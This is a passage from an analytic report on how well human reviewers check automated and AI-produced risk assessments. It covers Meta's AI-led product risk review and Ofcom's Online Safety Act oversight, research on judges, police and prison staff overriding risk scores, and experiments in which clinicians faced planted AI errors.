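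Krieger did see room for streamlining, and Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought automated flags could reduce duplicated work if people still provided checks and balances. All the comments NPR quoted are informed opinions about incentives. None includes figures for how many risks Meta's reviewers used to catch or miss, so they provide no baseline for judging the new system.

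Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an analysis for the American privacy group EPIC. They argue that AI cannot identify new risks because it reproduces patterns from its training data. They add that a system trained on Meta's past approvals would learn the company's past tolerance for risk.

Their second argument is more convincing. An AI system can raise a risk that no earlier assessment mentioned, for example by comparing a proposed feature with a new law. But if reviewers wrongly approved a certain kind of product in the past, a system trained on their decisions may well approve the next one.

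One of Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji's own examples also shows that Meta's human reviewers could fail badly. An internal policy had allowed Meta's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji write that legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. According to a letter from the Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a British suicide prevention charity, a Meta spokesperson later acknowledged that the chatbot guidelines had been a mistake. A fair test of the automated process would compare the risks it misses with those that people miss on the same products.

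### Meta's account in March 2026

Meta described the system publicly in March 2026, when Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company was turning its privacy review into a wider "Risk Review" programme with AI at its core. The programme also covers safety, security and legal compliance. Meta carries out "tens of thousands" of risk and compliance reviews a year.

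The AI fills in documents in advance, identifies relevant requirements and scans product proposals for problems. It can also find gaps in a product's code while engineers are still writing it, when problems are easier to fix than on the day before launch. Protti wrote that Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". In most cases the AI does "a first pass", while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact cases.

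This largely confirms NPR's report that Meta no longer wanted manual review to be the default. It also suggests that the AI does more than Sherman had described, which was applying rules that people wrote in advance.

| Account | What the system does | When specialists get involved | Checks on other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn and Bond, from internal documents | Gives an "instant decision" with requirements | New risks, or when the product team asks | The product team's own verification; audits, according to Meta |
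| Sherman, speaking to the IAPP | Applies rules written by people | Flagged issues and areas without automation | A final human review, in one hypothetical example |
| Protti | Does a first pass in most cases | Double-checking, with a focus on new and high-impact cases | "Ongoing oversight" |

Protti doesn't explain what double-checking involves. An expert might compare every AI assessment with the product before launch, or look at a sample of assessments some weeks later. Protti says the programme delivers "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no audit results, override rates or catch rates. Protti also doesn't say how long experts spend on each review, which matters when there are tens of thousands of reviews.

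The audits that Meta mentioned to NPR could provide some of this information. If auditors examined 500 randomly chosen automated decisions and found that ten had missed a serious risk, the system would be missing serious risks in about 2% of cases, or more if the auditors overlooked some. Meta could also report how many of those ten products had already launched.

Pre-filled documents are another possible source of error. If the AI drafts the description of a product and then bases its assessment on that description, a mistake in the first can carry over into the second. The product team would have to notice it, and a busy team may accept a form that looks complete.

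### The "suitable and sufficient" standard

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media and search services to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on them. Services that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children. Both assessments must be "suitable and sufficient". Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

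Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) explains what the standard means for illegal content. An assessment should be specific to the service and reflect its risks accurately, so that the company understands them well enough to choose appropriate safety measures. The company must consider 18 kinds of illegal content, including terrorism, fraud and intimate image abuse, and rate the risk of each as negligible, low, medium or high. It must also consider the service's users, features, algorithms and business model, and how people may use the service in unintended ways.

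Ofcom expects every company to base its ratings on evidence, including user complaints and other relevant data that it already holds. If these are not enough for an accurate assessment, the company should consider further evidence from sources such as product tests, independent experts or external audits. It must also keep a record of how it carried out the assessment. Before making any significant change to a service's design or operation, it must assess the risks of that change.

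None of this rules out an AI-written assessment, but an AI system could easily produce one that covers all 18 kinds of content and still gets the ratings wrong. A reviewer would have to compare the ratings with the complaints and other data to find out.

These legal assessments differ from Meta's internal reviews. The Act requires an assessment of each service and of each significant change to it, whereas Meta reviews tens of thousands of projects a year, many of them presumably minor. An internal review could supply evidence for a legal assessment, but NPR's documents concerned the internal process and did not show that AI was writing the assessments that British law requires of Meta.

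### The campaigners' letter and Ofcom's answer

A week after NPR's report, 24 organisations and individuals sent Ofcom's chief executive a letter, the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025). The signatories included the children's charity NSPCC, the Internet Watch Foundation and Arturo Bejar, a former integrity lead at Meta. They asked Ofcom to state publicly that it would not normally consider an assessment produced "wholly or predominantly" by automation to be suitable and sufficient.

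One advantage of such a rule is that a regulator may find it easier to establish how a company produced an assessment than whether every rating is right, since some mistakes show up only after people have been harmed. But "predominantly" is hard to define. An AI system might write nearly all of an assessment, and experts might then spend weeks testing each rating against user data. Under the campaigners' proposal, that assessment could fail while a careless one written by hand passed this part of the test.

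The letter also suggested that Meta might have to assess the risks of changing its review process. Under the Act, an assessment must take governance into account. If a company relies on specialist reviewers to keep dangerous features off its service, removing those reviewers could increase the risk to users even if no features change.

Ofcom first responded within days. It said that it was reviewing the concerns and that the staff who completed, reviewed and approved a risk assessment must sign it, according to Figueiredo's *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern* (2025), a report for the news service MLex. On 19 June, two Ofcom executives said platforms could use AI to help complete their assessments as long as people were involved and remained accountable, Figueiredo reported in *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge* (2025).

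Ofcom therefore did not adopt the rule the campaigners wanted. The executives' answer makes clear who is responsible but, like Oregon's sign-off rule, sets a low standard for review.

### What Ofcom found in the first assessments

Ofcom's answer relied on identifiable people taking responsibility, but 69 of the 104 company records it analysed from the first year of the duties named no responsible person, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Ofcom found "notable issues" in the records, and in *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) it told companies to improve their governance, use relevant evidence and analyse their services' features more thoroughly.

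The Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) reports that no social media platform rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm and depression. One major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed. The charity called such ratings "not credible" and criticised Ofcom for relying on private discussions instead of enforcement.

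Companies have a reason to choose low ratings, because higher ones can require them to add more safety measures. People can underrate risks for this reason without AI. But an AI system trained on such assessments would probably produce more low ratings, and a reviewer who shared the company's interest in them would have little reason to object.

Outside review changed some of the results. Ofcom (2026) told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns about their assessments, and all of them submitted revised versions or more information. Ofcom thought Snapchat's first revision still did not accurately reflect the likelihood of illegal content. After Ofcom said it was considering enforcement action, Snapchat reassessed every harm, and its ratings changed "across the board".

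Ofcom's reviewers had no stake in Snapchat's launch dates and could threaten the company with a fine if it ignored them. Their task was also manageable, although the 104 records came to more than 10,000 pages. No regulator could examine every product review inside a company of Meta's size as closely.

In April, Ofcom sent binding requests to 30 companies for more than 70 second-year assessments, due by 31 July, according to its *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026). Companies also had to name the person responsible, according to an Ofcom bulletin (2025). In May, Ofcom (2026) announced that five services had promised to notify it whenever they updated an assessment before a significant change, which goes beyond their legal duties. This could let Ofcom question an assessment before the change reaches children.

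Ofcom can also overrule a company's rating. In a provisional decision in its *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge*, Ofcom proposed to treat an image-sharing service as though a proper assessment had found a high risk of child sexual abuse images. The company would then have the safety duties that come with that rating, despite its poor assessment.

### The investigation into Instagram Instants

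On 6 October Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants, a photo-sharing feature, before launching it in May. It was Ofcom's first investigation into Meta under the Online Safety Act (Fox, 2026). Ofcom is examining the risk of illegal content and the risks to children.

Instants sends a photo as soon as the user takes it and then offers an "undo" button. The photo disappears once the recipient has viewed it. *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (The News International, 2026) reported that many users did not realise photos were sent immediately and accidentally shared pictures they had taken only to try the feature.

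Meta said it had carried out a risk analysis and briefed Ofcom several times before the launch, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*. It also pointed out that Instants blocks screenshots and forwarding. The dispute therefore seems to be about whether the assessment was good enough. In the press reports, neither Ofcom nor Meta mentions AI, so the investigation is not evidence that automated review failed.

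Accidental sharing, however, shows what a questionnaire could miss. If the team were asked on a form whether users can withdraw a photo, it could truthfully answer yes, because the feature has an "undo" button. Someone who tried the feature, or watched a few teenagers use it, would be more likely to notice that people send photos before they realise they need the button.

Ofcom can demand Meta's records of how it assessed Instants, but the public may never see them. In February 2026 Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for Meta's children's risk assessments because the law prohibits it from disclosing such information without the company's consent. The Act requires the largest services, known as Category 1, to publish a summary of their findings, including the levels of risk. Meta has reportedly appealed against Ofcom's decision to put Instagram and WhatsApp in that category. Even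 if the appeal fails, Meta need not say in the summaries whether a specialist, a product team or an AI system chose the ratings.

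## Risk scores in courts, policing and child protection: what officials did with them

Public authorities have used risk scores for decades, and researchers have seen far more of their records than of Meta's. Most of the studies date from before 2025 and concern simple statistical tools, some of them little more than a checklist with points. None of the studies tested how officials review a language model's output, but they are the longest record of what officials do with a machine-made assessment when someone's liberty or safety depends on it.

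All the officials could depart from the score. Spanish police officers did so in about one case in twenty, and judges in Utah did so in about half of cases.

### Kentucky's instruction to its judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides on what conditions the person can leave jail before trial. The judge may require a payment, known as money bail or cash bail, or accept a promise to return. Kentucky has scored defendants for this purpose since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the score and recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk.

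*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how this worked. A court employee interviewed the defendant and answered a list of yes-or-no questions, mostly about past offences and missed court dates. Each answer added points. A total of up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The employee then phoned a judge and reported the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided within a few minutes. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

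Before Kentucky's risk assessment law took effect, judges released only 32% of defendants without money bail, although about 90% had a low or moderate rating. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the share of defendants released would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation under the law, but it rose by only 4. A separate study by Megan Stevenson found that even this increase wore off over the following years as judges returned to their old habits.

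Albright's results look more favourable to the recommendations. In about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, decisions not to require money became 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. Some of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the score; Albright estimates that judges used it in only about 80% of cases before the law. For defendants just below the high-risk threshold, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40%.

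The two sets of figures measure different things. Some defendants would have paid bail and gone home anyway, so waiving the payment does not always lead to an extra release. Albright's data also end after two years, before much of the effect had time to fade.

Judges also responded unevenly to the scores. Albright found that they departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. That fits selective adherence, which means following a machine only when it agrees with one's own beliefs, though judges may also have heard things about a case that the score left out. Release rates differed widely between counties. *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, reports that 17% of defendants in Boyd County were released without a financial condition in 2018, compared with 65% in neighbouring Lawrence County.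 Both counties were under the same state law, though their defendants may have differed.

Kentucky later took some of these decisions away from judges by releasing low-level arrestees automatically, with no bail. Albright (2025) reports in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the programme cut the hours arrestees spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests could be due to chance.

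### Recommendations and blame

Kentucky judges already had defendants' risk levels before they began receiving recommendations. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points after the recommendations arrived, even for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors and whom any judge could see were low-risk. This suggests that the recommendations did more than convey information.

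Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would get the blame. In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail if

chance of misconduct if released × blame for it > chance that bail leads to detention × blame for the detention

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, meaning missing a court date or being arrested again, and the judge would suffer 10 units of blame for it. The expected blame for releasing the defendant without money bail is 2 units. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, for which the judge would suffer 3 units, so its expected blame is 1.5 units and the judge requires it. If the state recommends release, the judge can say after any misconduct that the law favored release. If that lowers the blame for misconduct to 6 units, the expected blame for release falls to 1.2 units, and the judge releases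 the same defendant without money bail.

Officials are blamed far more for mistaken releases than for mistaken detentions because usually only the mistaken releases come to light. Nobody can show that a person in jail would have behaved well if released.

The Kentucky results are consistent with this account but do not prove it. A conscientious judge might also follow a recommendation because the legislature has expressed a view about how much risk the public should bear. However, Albright cites cases where officials felt exposed to criticism, including a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail killed someone. Critics complained that the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

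### Two trials of one score

Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere have tested a newer tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in randomised trials. The tool uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent offence. Local rules then turn the ratings into a recommendation on bail.

In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners, whom the researchers call judges, saw the risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases. They always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and a defence lawyer sometimes told them about the person's job, family and time in the area, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first paper on the experiment. One commissioner, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, called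 a case "a close call" and followed the assessment.

Randomisation lets researchers compare judges' errors even though there is no record of how detained people would have behaved if released. Suppose 2,000 defendants are split at random into two groups of 1,000, and judges see the score only in the second. In each group they release 750 people and require cash from 250. In the first group 120 of those released miss court, and in the second 100 do. Because the split is random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released. The judges who saw the score must therefore have required cash from about 20 more of those people, and from about 20 fewer who would have turned up. They made about 40 fewer errors, and we can calculate this without knowing the total number of errors in either group.

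Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) examined 1,891 first arrests in Dane County. Judges' decisions differed from the AI recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and in 24.5% when they had. When judges who saw the recommendation departed from it, they were usually more lenient. They released 48% of the people it recommended for cash bail and required cash bail from 11% of those it recommended releasing.

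Seeing the score did not reduce judges' error rate. Judges were also no better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judges made, mainly because it would have meant cash bail for more people who would have behaved well without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a large language model in the judge's place, and it too did worse than the judges. However, a model available in 2024 is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

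They describe these results as an illustration of their method, based on interim data. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) delivered the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, in January 2024. Well before then, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that the county would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020. Commissioners may still ignore the assessment, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

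The same research group ran a larger trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from it. Utah's judges made their first decision without a hearing. They logged into an online system and read the charges, the officer's sworn statement and any criminal history they chose to look up. In half of cases, they also read the assessment.

These judges were much harsher than the tool. When it recommended release without cash, they still required cash in about 80% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation, and in 72% if they had. Overall, their decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 58% of cases when they had not seen them and 52% when they had.

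Officials in Utah rejected the assessment about twice as often as those in Wisconsin, and mostly for the opposite reason. But in both states, seeing the recommendation increased agreement by only about six percentage points. Much of the override rate reflects how strict local judges already were compared with the people who wrote the local rules for turning scores into recommendations.

Imai and colleagues also question whether following a risk score is the right goal. The score estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, not whether cash bail would help. They distinguish defendants who would behave well either way, those whom bail would stop from reoffending, those who would reoffend regardless, and those whom bail would push into crime. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant without cash bail has overridden the score. If that defendant would reoffend regardless, the score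 was accurate, but the judge may still have made the better decision because bail would not have prevented the new offence. An override log would record this decision in the same way as a careless override.

### Judges against the algorithm they overruled

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most direct test of whether overrides help. It covers bail decisions made in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. About 60 judges worked in rotating shifts, so a defendant's judge depended largely on the time of arrest, which made the assignment close to random.

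Judges received a report with the tool's recommendation, its scores and every factor behind them. The report also contained information the tool did not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the person was homeless, and any concerns a pretrial officer had added. Judges generally decided from this report before the video hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 18% of recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

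A judge might override the tool because they want to release more people, even if they agree with it about who is riskiest, or because they think it has the wrong people. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 15 of them miss court or are arrested again. The fair comparison is with the 80 defendants the algorithm ranks as safest. If only 12 of those would miss court or be arrested again, the algorithm is the better predictor.

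Some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released were in jail, so no one knows how they would have behaved on release. The researchers estimated this from similar defendants who happened to come before more lenient judges. The result depends heavily on that estimate. Without it, the data would be consistent with anywhere from none to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

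The other 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, for similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

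This seems to conflict with the Dane County result, where judges did better than the score alone, but the two studies treated strictness differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted unnecessary cash bail as an error, and the Wisconsin tool made that error often because its recommendations were stricter than the judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues adjusted for differences in strictness before making comparisons. A tool can rank people well but have a badly chosen threshold. In that case, ignoring the threshold improves decisions, but second-guessing the ranking may make them worse.

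### Spanish police and VioGén

Spain's police have used a risk tool called VioGén in domestic violence cases since 2007. When a woman reports abuse, an officer fills in a standard questionnaire from her answers, and the system rates her risk of further violence. The rating determines how much protection she gets, and judges can use it when they consider restraining orders. Officers may raise the automatic rating if they think it is too low, but they may not lower it.

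Spanish police officers keep the risk rating produced by VioGén, the country's system for assessing domestic violence cases, 95% of the time. Eticas's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports this figure, and Spanish officials gave the New York Times a similar one. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that investigates algorithms, concluded that the system was automated in practice, with little human oversight, according to findings reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Officers who felt overworked changed even fewer ratings.

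According to Eticas (2024), the organisation offered the Interior Ministry a free, confidential audit. When nothing came of the offer, it carried out an external audit in 2021 with a foundation that supports survivors of domestic violence. The ministry replied that the audit was based on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments since 2007 (elDiario.es, reproduced in the AI Incident Database). That is a fair objection to the interview findings, such as the 80% of women who reported problems with the system, but it does not affect the 95% figure, which officials have confirmed.

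Accounts of the officers' training differ. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times article, reports that police learn to overrule the system when the evidence calls for it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* found that few officers had any education in gender-based violence and that some relied on the software blindly. Professor López-Ossorio, who defends the tool, told ABC News that officers with long experience of it tend to trust it and that it reduces individual officers' biases.

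Of the women with a negligible VioGén risk rating, 8% later reported further harm, as did 14% of those with a low rating. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low rating.

None of this shows how many mistakes a better reviewer would have caught. Some women correctly rated as low risk will still be harmed, and if most women get a low or negligible rating, many of those killed will have had one even if the tool ranks risks well. It would be more useful to know what happened after officers raised a rating. If officers raised 5% of five million assessments, those 250,000 cases would be enough for a detailed comparison with similar women whose rating stayed the same.

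The Interior Ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025. It abolished the negligible category, so every woman who reports abuse now starts with at least a low rating. This higher minimum does not depend on officers spotting the women whom the old system had underrated. The EU AI Act's oversight rules for tools that predict who will become a victim of crime do not apply yet.

### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

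Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, a tool that uses 43 risk factors to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend or be violent. The University of Barcelona began developing it for the Catalan government in 2009. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit in the Catalan justice department's repository, examines the tool's weighted sums and logistic regression, both standard statistical techniques. Judges receive RisCanvi's conclusions in reports on prisoners who apply for parole, and the tool affected the cases of about 7,713 people in 2022, according to Euronews (2024).

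About 750 people work every day with RisCanvi, the risk assessment algorithm used in Catalan prisons. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, prison professionals make the final evaluation and may disagree with the algorithm, but their conclusion matches it in the great majority of cases. They reportedly change only a few percent of ratings. Eticas thought staff accepted the rating by default. It also noted that the authorities had published little evidence, mainly one study of 410 prisoners released temporarily in 2010.

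A judge who reads a parole report sees a risk rating that prison staff have already endorsed. The staff and the algorithm may appear to have reached the same rating independently, but the staff may only have left the algorithm's rating unchanged.

In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict violent reoffending with the help of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. An earlier version of the paper (2022) reported that participants recruited for their relevant background predicted more accurately than online crowdworkers under the same conditions. In focus groups, professionals rejected full automation but thought such a tool useful for training, making assessments more consistent and double-checking difficult cases.

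More recent evidence suggests that missing assessments may matter as much as unquestioned ones. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time. Staff had either never assessed them or let their assessments expire after six months. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, but a more accurate one would not have helped prisoners whom nobody had assessed.

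### Wrong scores on a child protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, comes closest in this record to having a measured catch rate. Call workers at the county's hotline decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, a statistical tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, calculated from public records about the family.

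For a time, a fault caused some of the inputs to be miscalculated, so workers saw wrong scores without knowing it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compared the scores workers saw with those the tool should have shown. Workers' decisions changed after the tool was introduced, which shows that they used it. But they followed it less often when the score was wrong than when it was right, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

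*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains in its summary of the study that workers could do this because they could look up families' correct history in the county's own data systems. The faulty inputs concerned families' earlier contact with child welfare services, so a worker who saw a low score and then read about three earlier investigations had a reason to doubt the score.

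The same protection would not have worked if the tool had read the history correctly but given it too little weight. The records would have matched the inputs, and the worker would have had nothing concrete to object to.

Later research in Allegheny found that workers' discretion also reduced racial disparity. A 2022 paper by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of decisions and calculated that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children, compared with 9% under the workers' decisions. In Kentucky, judges' departures from the score seem to have disadvantaged Black defendants, so the effect of discretion on fairness varies.

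### Why some officials accepted nearly everything

The table shows how often officials rejected the tool's output and what other information they had. The rates are not strictly comparable because Spanish officers could change a rating in only one direction.

| Place | Who decides | Share not followed | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Court commissioners | 25% | Sworn police account, lawyers at a hearing |
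| Utah | Judges working from files | 52% | Sworn police account, criminal history searches |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Judges, mostly before the hearing | 18% | Charges, living situation, officer's concerns |
| Spain (VioGén) | Police officers | About 5% | The woman's account, which feeds the score |
| Catalonia (RisCanvi) | Prison professionals | Reportedly a few percent | Staff's knowledge of the prisoner, which feeds the score |
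| Allegheny County | Hotline workers | Higher when the score was wrong | The family's records |

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city and in Kentucky decided within minutes and still rejected many recommendations, so lack of time does not explain the pattern. Time pressure may lower the quality of overrides more than their number, since a hurried judge can reject a score on instinct as quickly as accept it. In Spain, however, the officers who felt overworked intervened less, perhaps because raising a rating means arranging more protection.

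The effort needed to override a default explains little by itself about what officials did. An override took a few words in Kentucky and a supervisor's approval in Allegheny, yet Allegheny workers still sought that approval when scores were wrong. Defaults do matter in determining whether a score takes effect without a human decision. A VioGén rating stands unless an officer acts, whereas a bail judge must decide every case and receives the score only as advice.

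The Kentucky results and judges' own accounts give better support to the idea that judges fear blame. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), by the sociologist Sino Esthappan, examines how judges' concern for their legitimacy shapes their use of pretrial scores. According to TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), a news report on the study, judges often deferred to the score when they saw a charge as a result of poverty or addiction, because a mistake would do little harm to their reputation. But fear of blame does not seem to be decisive, since judges in the mid-Atlantic city released people in more than half of the cases where the tool recommended detention.

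Disagreement about policy explains many of the high departure rates. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*, an article by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan. Those local judges, like judges in Utah and Kentucky, wanted money bail more often than it was recommended. They had their own view of how much risk was acceptable and the independence to act on it. A police officer has less of both, and the ministry has already chosen the protection measures that come with VioGén's ratings.

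Whether review catches errors may depend most on where the information comes from. Spanish officers and Catalan prison staff enter much of the information that their tools use. Their judgement has already shaped the score before they see it, so their high rate of agreement with it is less surprising than it sounds, and some of it may be justified. But an officer who misunderstands a woman's answer will enter the mistake in the questionnaire and then see a rating consistent with it. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, could compare the score with records that the fault had not corrupted.

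## Clinicians reviewing AI assessments that are sometimes wrong

The wrong scores on Allegheny County's child protection hotline were accidental, and researchers could study them because they could recalculate the correct scores afterwards. In medicine, researchers introduce errors deliberately. They take cases with a known diagnosis, give clinicians wrong AI advice on some of them, and count how often the clinicians follow it.

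This makes it possible to calculate a catch rate, but a low one doesn't prove that the AI caused the mistakes. Suppose clinicians misdiagnose 45% of the cases on which the AI is wrong. If they would have misdiagnosed 40% of those cases unaided, most of the mistakes happened because the cases were hard, but if the unaided figure is only 15%, most came from following the AI. A good experiment therefore also measures how clinicians do without the AI.

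### A heart-sound system that gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an AI system that doctors have reason to trust begins to fail. With the system's help, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its answers so that it became less reliable with every ten recordings.

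| Recordings | AI answers that were right | Planted errors | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81%, lower than the AI alone |
| 11–20 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Higher than the AI alone, lower than unaided participants |
| 21–30 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Higher than the AI alone, lower than unaided participants |
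| 31–40 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58%, lower than unaided participants |

In the last block every AI answer was wrong, so the participants' 58% accuracy was also the rate at which they caught the AI's errors. Tossing a coin would have produced 50%. In the first block, where the AI was right nine times out of ten, participants had the opposite problem of rejecting correct answers. Accepting every AI answer would have led to about half as many mistakes as they made.

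Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: a doctor with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least as well as the doctor alone. Their participants did no better than the AI alone while it was reliable, and worse than doctors alone once it had deteriorated.

Few of them noticed the deterioration. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%) reported that the system had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5.

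*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they could not easily judge the model's overall performance.

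### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The heart-sound study also tested cognitive forcing, a design that makes reviewers think before they accept an AI's answer. Half of the participants classified each recording and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their answers. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start. The researchers expected those who judged first to catch more of the AI's errors.

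Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, but in the last block the participants who judged first did worse, with 52% right compared with 65%. This is only weak evidence that judging first is harmful. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied so much that the gap in the last block, taken alone, could be due to chance.

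These participants' first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, so their own judgement was still reasonable, but some then abandoned it for the AI's wrong one. Their confidence in their first answers had clearly fallen by the third block, while their trust in the system did not clearly fall until the fourth.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% accuracy figure may have led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. If so, the AI Act's rule that providers must state a system's accuracy could have an unwanted side effect, because a figure that was true at launch could later make a malfunction harder to recognise.

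The study calls all its participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The analysis found no effect of experience, but with so few experienced doctors it could easily have missed a modest one. The first block contained only one AI error, so it shows almost nothing about how well people catch rare mistakes. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign, so they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong answers.

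The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, but the steady accuracy of the first answers suggests that it was not the main cause. Participants also had little information besides the recording. A doctor with a patient in the room could take a blood pressure reading or ask about symptoms, and might have more reason to stick to a first judgement.

### Language-model advice with planted errors

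The heart-sound system gave one-word answers, whereas a language model's output can include several diagnoses and arguments for them, which is closer to a written risk assessment. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of such advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

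Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six fictitious cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The other 22 received error-free recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

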